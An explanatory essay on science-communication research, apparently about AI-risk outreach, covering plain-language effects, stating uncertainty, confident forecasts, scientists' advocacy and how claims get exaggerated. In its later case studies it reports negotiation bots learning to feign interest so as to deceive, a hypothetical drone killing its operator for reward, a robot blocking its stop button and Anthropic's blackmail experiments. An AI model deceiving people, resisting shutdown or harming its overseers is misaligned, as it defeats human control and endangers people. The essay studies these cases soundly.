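Within about 48 hours of the thread, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Trump continued to dismiss warnings of extinction and to treat AI development as an economic priority.

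Much of this was already under way. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, by Nolan's count, had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Two days before the thread, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published a blog post supporting voluntary slowing and binding rules for every company. The summer's break-ins had given politicians and executives a reason to act whether or not Coxon resigned. Coxon probably prompted some of that week's statements, but paddo noted on 13 September that the government's plan for reviewing new models, announced in August, was still voluntary and unpublished.

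## Experiments on simplified, confident and partisan science messages

Too much was changing in September 2026 for pollsters to isolate the effect of Jacob Coxon's thread. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a message. If the groups are large enough, they differ on average only in what they read, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the message. Psychologists and political scientists have run many such experiments on messages about medicine, climate change and official statistics. They have mostly measured credibility and readers' confidence in their own judgement, and have only occasionally measured understanding.

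Researchers often report an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If *d* is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time.

### Easy texts and confident readers

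Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and colleagues demonstrated the easiness effect in 2012 with short texts that argued for medical claims. One version of each text was full of technical terms, and the other used everyday words instead. After reading the easy version, people agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to ask an expert.

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) compared two versions of a text that made the same argument about a complicated subject. According to the paper, readers who find a text easy to follow wrongly conclude that they can also judge whether it is right.

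It makes sense that more people agree with a text when they can follow it, because someone who can't follow the jargon can't weigh the argument. Feeling less need for an expert is harder to defend, because readers can't tell from plain wording what the text has left out.

The same group then tested published articles on 73 Germans with a range of educational backgrounds. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes the experiment for the British Psychological Society. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them about a health claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure, and then read an article about it. Each participant read four articles, two from sources for specialists and two from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*. Participants found both kinds credible, but after the popular articles they agreed more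 with the claims, felt surer that they understood the issue, and were less likely to want an expert's opinion. Popular articles differ from specialist ones in more than difficulty, so the 2012 experiment is better evidence that easy wording is the cause.

Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler next asked whether the effect depends on what readers already believe. They recruited 43 German students who were convinced that people are the main cause of climate change. Each student read two texts that attributed climate change to human activity and two that attributed it to natural causes, such as changes in the sun. In each pair, one text was easy to read and the other was full of jargon.

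When the text fitted the students' beliefs, they rated the easy version's author 5.40 out of 7 for credibility and the difficult version's author 3.95. Their wish to consult an expert averaged 3.88 after the easy version and 4.86 after the difficult one. When the text contradicted their beliefs, its difficulty made no significant difference to either rating. Scharrer and colleagues concluded that easy wording sways only readers who already agree.

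The students' agreement with the claims, which they rated before and after reading, fits that conclusion less well.

| Text | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits beliefs, easy | 5.58 | 5.63 | +0.05 |
| Fits beliefs, difficult | 5.30 | 4.79 | −0.51 |
| Contradicts beliefs, easy | 2.63 | 3.16 | +0.53 |
| Contradicts beliefs, difficult | 2.88 | 2.95 | +0.07 |

Compared with jargon, easy wording raised students' ratings by nearly the same amount for claims they believed (0.56 points) and claims they rejected (0.46 points). Scharrer and colleagues relied on the ratings after reading, and even there the contrast between the two kinds of claim was only marginally significant. An experiment on 43 students isn't conclusive, but it gives communicators some reason to hope that plain language works on sceptics too. It also suggests that jargon itself weakens belief,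 since the difficult texts made students doubt claims they had accepted a few minutes earlier.

Most AI safety outreach now happens on video, where until recently nobody had looked for the effect. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) made cartoon videos about four psychology papers for *A new dimension of simplified science communication*. For each paper, one video used the scientific abstract as its script and another used the plain-language summary written by the paper's authors. They showed one of the two sets to each of 179 students at German-language universities, none of whom were studying psychology.

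The plain videos were easier to follow, and students who watched them rated the research as more trustworthy, at 5.16 against 4.56 on a seven-point scale (*d* of about 0.6). These students were also more confident that they could evaluate the study, at 3.52 against 3.11 (*d* of about 0.3), though both scores were below the middle of the scale. The two groups did not differ significantly in how able they felt to make a decision without further information, or in how much they wanted to find out more.

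About half of the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect and how to resist it, but the video made no detectable difference. Salzmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a label warning that fact-checkers disputed the text made readers more sceptical, though they still found the easy version more persuasive than the difficult one. Opening a simple video with "this is a simplification" would probably do little to reduce the easiness effect.

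The effect on credibility is less certain than the effect on confidence. *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,467 lay readers. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which prevents them from choosing the analysis with the most exciting result. They separately varied how easy each summary was to read and how scientific its style was. Readers trusted the scientific style more, but easy wording had no effect on trust. Three of the four researchers had earlier found that plain summaries seemed more credible, so they had no obvious wish to overturn that result.

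In that earlier experiment, on 166 people, Martin Kerwer and colleagues (2021) also found that people who read a plain summary understood the research more accurately than people who read the abstract. Some of the extra confidence in these experiments may therefore be justified. To show that readers are overconfident, a researcher would have to compare their confidence with how well they judge claims, and most of these experiments measured only confidence.

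Plain language therefore seems to help readers understand a text's content while making them more willing to judge without help. The second effect matters most when a short explanation leaves out a lot. Someone who has watched Robert Miles explain why a robot might block its stop button understands a real problem, but may not suspect that theorists have also described conditions under which the robot would let people press it.

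### Admitting uncertainty

Stephen Schneider thought scientists who mentioned every doubt would struggle to win public support. Many scientists and journalists share this worry, and some leave doubts out because of it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested a narrow version of the worry in five experiments with a total of 5,780 people.

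In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

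On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement lowered it significantly. Trust in the people who wrote the report changed little, averaging 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 in the same order.

Trust in a number is different from trust in its source, and a speaker's credibility depends on the second. A reader who learns that a figure is uncertain should rely on it less. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number slightly (*d* = −0.15) and left trust in the source almost unchanged (−0.03). A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number much more (−0.55) and trust in the source a little (−0.21).

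Words probably reduced trust more than the range did because they were vague. The range shows that the error is about 5% either way, but "some uncertainty" gives no size, and readers seem to have assumed a large error. They rated the number as far more uncertain after the words than after the range. When the text called the figure "estimated", trust did not fall, but readers did not notice any uncertainty either. Many popular accounts of AI risk use hedges of this kind, and their writers may think they have been honest about the uncertainty when readers have not noticed it.

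Van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with a national sample and a more heated subject, migration from the European Union. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but admitting uncertainty did not affect them differently from anyone else. The researchers then worked with the BBC, which showed visitors to its news website one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. The 1,531 readers who answered questions noticed when the article gave a range, but the range did not change their trust in the figure or the statisticians.

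The evidence is good for small margins of error in official statistics, but AI safety has few such figures. Statisticians calculate a range for unemployment from the size of their survey. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction has no such basis, and other specialists give estimates from under 1% to over 90%. An audience given a range that wide mostly learns that the experts disagree.

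Mentioning disagreement appears to do more harm than mentioning other kinds of uncertainty. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants, by the kind of uncertainty in the message. Most of the harm to belief or credibility came from experiments that showed experts or evidence in conflict, and none of these produced an overall benefit. Messages that admitted gaps in knowledge had mixed results. They concluded that numerical ranges and probabilities did no harm.

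That conclusion is a little too strong. Their own table includes work on chemical hazards by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, in which giving a range made an agency seem more trustworthy but less expert. Admitting doubt can thus make a speaker seem both more honest and less competent. Gustafson and Rice also counted how many experiments found a significant effect, which doesn't show how large the effects were.

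Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled results from 43 articles and found only small effects. Admitting the limits of current knowledge made speakers slightly more credible (*d* = 0.09). Reporting disagreement made attitudes to the message slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.12), as did giving a range (*d* = −0.15), though the last figure comes from only three studies. Neither practice had a significant effect on credibility.

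Average effects can hide differences between topics. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, gave 2,247 Americans messages about climate change, labels on genetically modified food and dangerous machinery. Mentioning disagreement among scientists did some harm in the climate change messages and none in the other two. Americans had heard decades of argument over whether climate scientists agree, so the mention may have reminded them of a reason for doubt.

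If these results carry over to AI, a communicator who mentions that Yann LeCun disagrees with Geoffrey Hinton about its dangers will persuade slightly fewer people but will probably seem about as trustworthy as before. That loss is small compared with the value of telling the audience something true and important. Leaving LeCun out may backfire later, when the audience hears of him from someone else.

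### Confident speakers who turn out to be wrong

People tend to believe confident speakers, so communicators have a reason to sound certain. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) compared two predictions: that confidence makes advisers more credible regardless of their record, and that it backfires once people learn the adviser was wrong.

Each prediction held, but under different conditions. When participants could see how accurate the advisers had been, confidence helped accurate advisers, while confident advisers who had been wrong got low credibility ratings. When the record was unavailable or cost money to see, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in paying to see a confident adviser's record.

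*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found the same penalty in a courtroom setting. A mistake in testimony hurt witnesses more if they had been sure of the mistaken point, and afterwards a hesitant witness could seem more credible than a confident one. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) then asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. People preferred the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy, even over one who had been more confident.

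This match is called calibration. A speaker is well calibrated if the things she calls 95% likely happen about 95% of the time, and the things she calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker is well calibrated and that she is a guesser, whose predictions come true half the time however sure she sounds. She says she is 95% sure of something, and it doesn't happen. The chance that she is well calibrated falls from 50% to

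0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 9%.

If she had said 60%, the same failure would have lowered the chance that she is well calibrated only to 44%. If the prediction comes true, that chance rises to 66% for the confident version and 55% for the cautious one. Great confidence therefore raises it by about 16 percentage points after a success and lowers it by 41 after a failure. With this listener, great confidence helps her on average only if she is right almost three-quarters of the time.

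Communicators who give dates expose themselves to this test. A claim about 2027 can be checked once the year is over, unlike the claim that AI will one day surpass people. If 2028 arrives without superintelligence, that won't disprove the probabilities behind "AI 2027", because they allowed for later dates. But a viewer who remembers only the title will see a confident prediction that failed, as many people did with Carl Sagan's forecast about the Kuwaiti oil fires. If events do follow the story, the same viewer will give the forecasters more credit than their probabilities deserve.

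Vagueness gives confident speakers some protection when they turn out to be wrong. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it only in their manner. Both kinds of confidence helped at first. After participants learned how badly the confident people had performed, they thought less of those who had stated their confidence than of cautious people. But they still preferred those who had only *acted* confident to cautious people, unless the display was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. A presenter who gravely says AI "could" kill everyone by 2030 would not be proved wrong if people survived past that year.

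Communicators who think about their reputations therefore have an incentive to be emphatic about the danger and vague about when it will arrive. This vagueness prevents the audience from finding out which speakers are reliable. Nobody will be left to reward a correct warning of extinction, so the audience can judge speakers who give such warnings only on smaller, earlier predictions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year or whether they will start to evade controls.

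People aren't always penalized for confident errors. In *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that people working in groups still thought well of colleagues after learning that those colleagues had been overconfident. Group members may like a confident colleague for reasons other than accuracy. A movement's supporters may likewise forgive a speaker whose predicted date proves wrong because they enjoy the speaker or share the cause, while outsiders who had only the prediction to judge the speaker by do not.

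### Scientists who take sides

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear people will stop trusting their research. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested whether this happens with a national sample of 1,235 American adults. Each read one of six statements by an invented climate scientist. The statements included a report of a scientific finding, a general call for action, and endorsements of two specific policies.

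The scientist was about equally credible after five of the six statements, including those urging people to act on climate change and calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell measurably only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. None of the statements changed trust in climate scientists in general.

The result is encouraging for researchers who want to speak up, but it doesn't rule out small losses. With about 200 people per statement, the experiment would probably have missed an effect much smaller than a *d* of 0.3. It also tested one statement by one man, whereas a public campaigner may repeat the recommendation for years.

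*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effects of the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Zhang told some of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the rest about the journal's new visual design. Donald Trump's supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those in the comparison group. They also requested 38% fewer *Nature* articles about COVID vaccines when offered them, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less.

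Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of either candidate. *Nature* therefore lost readers who had reason to need its vaccine articles, and gained almost nothing. Its editors replied that they would still endorse candidates when necessary. An editor might reasonably think that some elections justify the loss, but can no longer assume that endorsements do no harm.

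The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. A speaker who endorses a presidential candidate opposes the side that nearly half the country supports, while one who calls for limits on carbon dioxide names no opponent. Zhang also reported results for the two camps separately, and an average can make a large loss of trust in one group look mild. If a message lowers trust in the speaker by a full point among 40% of an audience and raises it by 0.1 points among the rest, the average falls by only 0.34 points.

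Surprise may also matter. Americans already expect climate scientists to want action on climate change, so they learn nothing new about a scientist who calls for it. They may not expect a climate scientist to favour nuclear power or a scientific journal to back a candidate. Surprise would explain the odd result for nuclear power, but so would the simpler fact that many Americans disliked the policy.

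Political remarks can also reduce an individual scientist's credibility, even without an endorsement. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) presented Americans with fictional profiles of academics whose social media posts varied in political strength. Participants found neutral academics the most credible and trusted the others less the further their posts leaned left or right, especially when the posts leaned away from the participant's own politics.

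It is unclear whether audiences would react to a call for an AI pause more as they do to a call for carbon limits or to an endorsement of Biden. American liberals have grown more worried about extinction from AI since 2023 while conservatives have not, so a researcher who repeats a request from that year may now lose more conservative listeners than before. Appearing beside politicians of one party would probably make this worse.

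### Radical voices and moderate ones

MIRI's demand for a ban on superintelligence may benefit moderate AI safety groups by making them look reasonable in comparison, or hurt them by making the public see everyone in the movement as an extremist. Sociologists call this influence of a movement's radicals on support for its moderates a radical flank effect.

Historians have found apparent examples of both. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, looked for the effect among 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same but varied the other group's demands and, separately, its tactics, which could be peaceful or include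 property destruction or violence.

Radical tactics by the other group increased support for the moderates, because participants saw the moderates as less radical by contrast and identified with them more. Radical *demands* did not have this effect.

Campaigners sometimes defend an extreme demand by saying that it makes a moderate one look acceptable. In AI safety, MIRI makes an extreme demand but uses peaceful tactics. The experiments give little support to the idea that such a demand helps moderates. They don't refute it either, because participants read brief descriptions only once, and an idea that sounds outlandish at first may sound ordinary after several years.

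Feinberg and Willer, with Chloe Kovacheff, had earlier reported six experiments on protest tactics such as blocking roads and vandalising property in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). Extreme tactics reduced support for the groups that used them and, in five of the six experiments, for the cause as well. A radical group may help its moderate allies while reducing support for their shared cause, so the experiments do not justify sabotage.

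Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, climbed gantries over the M25 motorway around London and stopped traffic over several days. The polling company YouGov questioned the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and much milder group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with larger increases among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

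A rise of 2.6 points amounts to about 37 people in this sample, and the study did not randomly assign people to hear about the protests. The United Nations climate summit in Egypt opened in the same week. Anyone who started following the news then would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the climate, and either could have made Friends of the Earth more appealing. Ostarek and his colleagues were careful to call the result a link. Some of them worked for Social Change Lab, which studies protest and is sympathetic to it. Simpson had also led the earlier experiments, so the two papers are not fully independent.

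Even so, the survey and the experiments support the same conclusion, and both concern tactics. Just Stop Oil's main demand at the time was an end to new oil and gas licences, which Friends of the Earth also wanted. The motorway protest therefore can't show what happens when a movement's radicals behave politely and ask for something most people find astonishing.

### Limits of one message and one answer

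Nearly all of these experiments last less than an hour, whereas a follower of an AI safety channel may watch it for years and hear its opponents in between. Gustafson and Rice left experiments with several separate messages out of their review, so even the largest collection of results is little help in understanding how trust grows or declines over time. The research on confident advisers is a partial exception because participants learned how a claim turned out, but they learned it within minutes. Outside the laboratory, that can take years, and people can forget who predicted what in the meantime.

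Most of the measures are also ratings with no consequences for participants, such as how far they trust a speaker or what they intend to do. Zhang's count of requested articles is valuable because it records a choice, though a small one. The measures also vary widely. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) lists 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies, so two conflicting results may come from measuring different things.

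Researchers have paid the least attention to whether people interpret a message correctly. Gustafson and Rice deliberately excluded experiments on this because they were interested in persuasion. Participants were also almost always laypeople. A video title might leave the public's trust in a communicator unchanged but greatly reduce machine-learning researchers' trust, and these experiments would not detect that.

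Finally, participants could often draw on something besides the message. The government publishes new unemployment figures every month, a court can compare a witness's testimony with other evidence, and most adults have heard about climate change for decades. About half of the students in Scharrer's climate experiment explained their verdict on a text by referring to what they already knew or believed. A person hearing for the first time that a superintelligent machine might resist shutdown has much less to draw on and may rely more on how clear, confident or likeable the speaker is. If so, the experiments understate how much a communicator's style matters when the subject is AI. But people with little prior knowledge may also be indifferent to the message and forget it by the next day, which an experimenter who questions them immediately would miss.

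## Comparisons of original claims with their public versions

Experimenters choose what their participants read, so their results don't show how often real newspapers, films and chatbots change what specialists said. To find that out, researchers compare original claims with their public versions and record the differences. They can also work out who made each change if they have the right documents.

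Comparisons should distinguish three kinds of change. Lost detail is information missing from the public version, such as how long a trial lasted. Added certainty makes a claim stronger than the original, for example by changing "may cause" to "causes". Deliberate omission is leaving something out because of how the audience might react. Comparing two texts can reveal lost detail and added certainty, but calling an omission deliberate requires evidence of the speaker's intent.

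### Health research, press releases and news

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerated health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked this claim against 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with its scientific paper and with any news stories that followed (668 stories in total).

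The researchers looked for advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's correlation supported, and conclusions about people that the paper had not drawn from its studies of animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, where "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks low, "might increase" ranks higher and "increases" ranks highest.

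| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Given the number of stories in each group, these rates imply that about 70% of the news stories with inflated causal claims followed a release that had already inflated them. For animal research the figure is about 85%. Scientists usually help draft these releases and have to approve them, so they had either added the certainty themselves or let a press officer add it. Sumner and colleagues held them mostly responsible.

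The comparison uses the published paper as its standard, although a paper can itself exaggerate or be too cautious. It also can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, since a press officer and a journalist might independently overstate a tempting result.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the earlier study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. Exaggeration in the news was still associated with exaggeration in the releases for causal claims and claims based on animal research, but not for advice. They suspected that the way they measured exaggerated advice was the problem. Under their measure, a reporter who adds a warning against eating too much chocolate to a story about its benefits counts as exaggerating, because the paper gave no such warning.

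Press officers may exaggerate because they expect more coverage, and exaggeration probably does help a little. Neither Sumner and colleagues nor Bratton and colleagues found a significant gain, but in both studies exaggerated releases got more coverage for all three types of exaggeration, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. The samples were too small to rule out a real advantage, and a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

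Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether more accurate press releases lead to more accurate news. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication. The researchers suggested changes to a random selection, and the press offices could refuse them. Some changes matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, using "may" or "linked to" for a correlation. Others added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.

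News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to improve the claims in the press release, and in 52% when they had not. The main claims in the stories hardly changed. The trial was a weak test because many press offices had already become more careful. Even without the researchers' suggestions, 82% of the main claims in the releases matched the evidence.

The differences look much larger when the stories are sorted by what the releases said. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release headline matched it well, and 32% of the time when it matched poorly. This comparison isn't randomised, so the gap may partly reflect careful press offices dealing with careful journalists. Neither analysis showed that cautious releases received less coverage.

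When a press release said whether the study could show cause and effect, 20% of the news stories did too, compared with under 1% when the release did not. Much of the certainty therefore comes from scientists and press officers, though journalists also leave out much of the detail.

These habits can change. Adams and colleagues found explicit caveats about causation in over 30% of draft releases on observational research, up from under 10% in 2014 and 2015. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstated causal claims fell after the 2014 study, though other pressures on press officers may have contributed.

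### *An Inconvenient Truth*

The 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* is largely a filmed lecture on climate change by Al Gore, a former American vice-president. The British government decided to send it to every state secondary school in England. Stuart Dimmock, a father and school governor, challenged the decision in court under a law against political indoctrination in schools.

In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, the judge, Burton (2007), accepted that a vast amount of research supported the film's main thesis, which was that temperatures were rising, mainly because of human emissions, that the harm would be serious if nobody acted, and that people could reduce it. He also found that the film departed from the scientific consensus in places, sometimes "in the context of alarmism and exaggeration". Both sides accepted his source for the consensus, the 2007 report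 of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

Dimmock's barrister had drawn up a long list of alleged errors. Burton considered nine of them strong enough to matter.

| What the film claimed or implied | What the judge concluded |
|---|---|
| Melting ice in Greenland or West Antarctica could raise the sea by 20 feet in the near future | A rise that large would take millennia |
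| Pacific islanders have had to evacuate to New Zealand | There was no evidence of such an evacuation |
| Warming could shut down the Atlantic current that helps to warm Europe | A shutdown was very unlikely, though the current might slow |
| Carbon dioxide and temperature fit each other exactly over 650,000 years | The two are connected, but the graphs didn't prove what Gore said |
| Global warming is melting the snows of Kilimanjaro | Scientists couldn't attribute the loss mainly to human activity |
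| Global warming dried up Lake Chad | Population growth, overgrazing and regional climate were likelier causes |
| Global warming caused Hurricane Katrina's devastation | There was not enough evidence |
| Polar bears are drowning as they swim long distances to find ice | The only study either side found reported four bears drowned in a storm |
| Warming is bleaching coral reefs | It was hard to separate warming from overfishing and pollution |

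Several of these points involve added certainty about causes, a fault that Sumner and colleagues later counted in press releases. Kilimanjaro and Katrina vividly illustrated a real trend, but scientists could not yet attribute either to it. The sea-level passage instead omitted the words "over thousands of years", which made a distant prospect seem near enough to require evacuating Manhattan. Gore, a communicator rather than a climate scientist, presented these claims himself, so no journalist had distorted them.

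The standard was slightly unfair to Gore, because the 2007 report came out after the film. Burton also stressed that he was applying a law about schools, not settling scientific questions, and put the word "errors" in quotation marks. The next day, *Al Gore's inconvenient judgment* (Smith, 2007) reported in The Times that the film "was littered with nine inconvenient untruths". This was firmer than the judgment, so the correction also became more certain in its public version. Schools could still show the film, with guidance notes that pointed out where it departed from mainstream scientific opinion.

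The film did affect what some people bought. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore effect*, studied purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects that reduce emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in American zip codes within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to zip codes further away. The two groups had similar buying patterns at other times, which makes it less likely that the rise occurred only because cinemas showed the film in greener areas.

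Few households bought offsets in 2006, so a 50% rise involved a small number of people. Jacobsen found little evidence that those who bought an offset because of the film bought another a year later. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, likewise concludes that the film raised awareness but had only a brief effect on behaviour. It also cites the sociologist Robert Brulle, who found that political leaders' positions, rather than Gore's film, were the main cause of the split between American parties over climate change.

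Nobody can tell from the sales figures whether the doubtful examples or the sound thesis persuaded buyers. But the examples gave Dimmock's lawyers most of their material. Even when a film is faithful on its main point, opponents will naturally quote any illustrations that are not.

### Chatbots with a secret language

In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech published a paper on teaching chatbots to bargain. Two programs had to divide some books, hats and balls, which had different values for each program. The researchers first trained the programs to imitate thousands of human negotiations, then had them practise bargaining for points.

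When both programs kept learning during practice, their messages drifted into repetitive, broken English. Their points depended only on the deal, so they weren't rewarded for good grammar. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they stopped one program from learning while the other practised against it. The paper mentions the problem only in passing.

In July one of its authors, Dhruv Batra, told the magazine Fast Company that such programs could "invent codewords for themselves". By the end of the month, newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut down its robots after they began talking in a language of their own. One headline said engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that researchers change the settings of experiments all the time.

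A specialist had therefore supplied the idea of a private code, a fair but colourful description of the way the programs' English had drifted. Journalists left out the reason for the drift and reported a routine adjustment as an emergency shutdown. According to the paper, the programs had also learned to feign interest in items they didn't value so that they could later appear to give something up. That result is more relevant to whether AI systems might deceive people, but the secret language story spread much more widely.

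### The drone that killed its operator

The second story began with Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force. In May 2023 he described to a conference in London a simulation in which a drone got points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to fire. The drone killed the operator. After the Air Force trained it not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

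The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary, and news organisations around the world repeated it in early June. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, but he maintained that the outcome was plausible.

Most journalists reported Hamilton's words accurately, so comparing the news with his talk would reveal few errors. Hamilton himself had presented an argument about what a badly designed system might do as something a system had done. Checking the story properly meant asking the Air Force about the experiment, which many outlets did only after publishing.

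The underlying argument is much the same as the off-switch paper's, and the retraction doesn't weaken it. But the retraction gave sceptics a good reason to doubt the next story of this kind, even though Anthropic really had run the blackmail experiments it reported two years later.

### Research summaries written by AI

Many people now ask a chatbot to explain a study. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They recorded whether each summary broadened the findings by extending a result about particular people to a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

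Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 65 with ChatGPT-4o, 46 with DeepSeek and 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised it further for ChatGPT-4o (to 80) and DeepSeek (to 87), but lowered it for Claude (to 24). Across the whole study, summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

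Some of these changes matter more than others. In one abstract, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", which dropped the dose and the time limit and added a claim about safety. But a summary also counted as broader if the abstract said that coffee "did not" increase a certain kind of irregular heartbeat and the summary said that it "does not". Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were true.

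Their own summary also overstates the result a little. They write that the models' summaries of abstracts were twice as likely as the originals to contain broad conclusions, but the figure is an odds ratio. Of the 200 abstracts, 54% had a broad conclusion, which is odds of 54 to 46. Doubling those odds gives a rate of about 70%, or 1.3 times as likely.

The researchers had already made their findings sound more certain, and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the press release from Peters's employer, went further by reporting "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure came from one model, LLaMA 3.3, under the instruction that backfired, and it measured broader conclusions, which may be accurate. The full headline of Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* adds that the newest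 models are "especially guilty". This matches the general trend but omits that ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent model in the study, did better than most of the other new models.

Later models still change how certain findings sound, though not all in the same direction. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for The New York Times. Another model then judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. Its judgments matched the average human judgment more closely than a typical person's did, though people often disagreed with one another.

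Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 56% of findings and raised it in 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed it in 70% and raised it in 50%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46% but raised it in only 15%, so it was about twice as likely to make a finding sound less certain as more certain. Excessive caution also misrepresents a finding. News reports of the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases, but journalists had written those for their own purposes and with more context.

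An explicit instruction to preserve certainty worked better than the general request for accuracy had in the earlier study. Together with instructions to keep the meaning and invent nothing, it cut the share of altered news versions from 64% to 42% and removed the overall tendency to inflate. Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from X-ray reports when it first paraphrased them, and of 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. A claim about AI that passes from a paper to a chatbot's summary, then to a script and a caption, may go through almost as many rewrites.

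In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), human judges compared summaries by people with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rated the human summaries more informative and more faithful, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. Given the easiness effect, readers of the more coherent summaries may feel more confident despite learning less.

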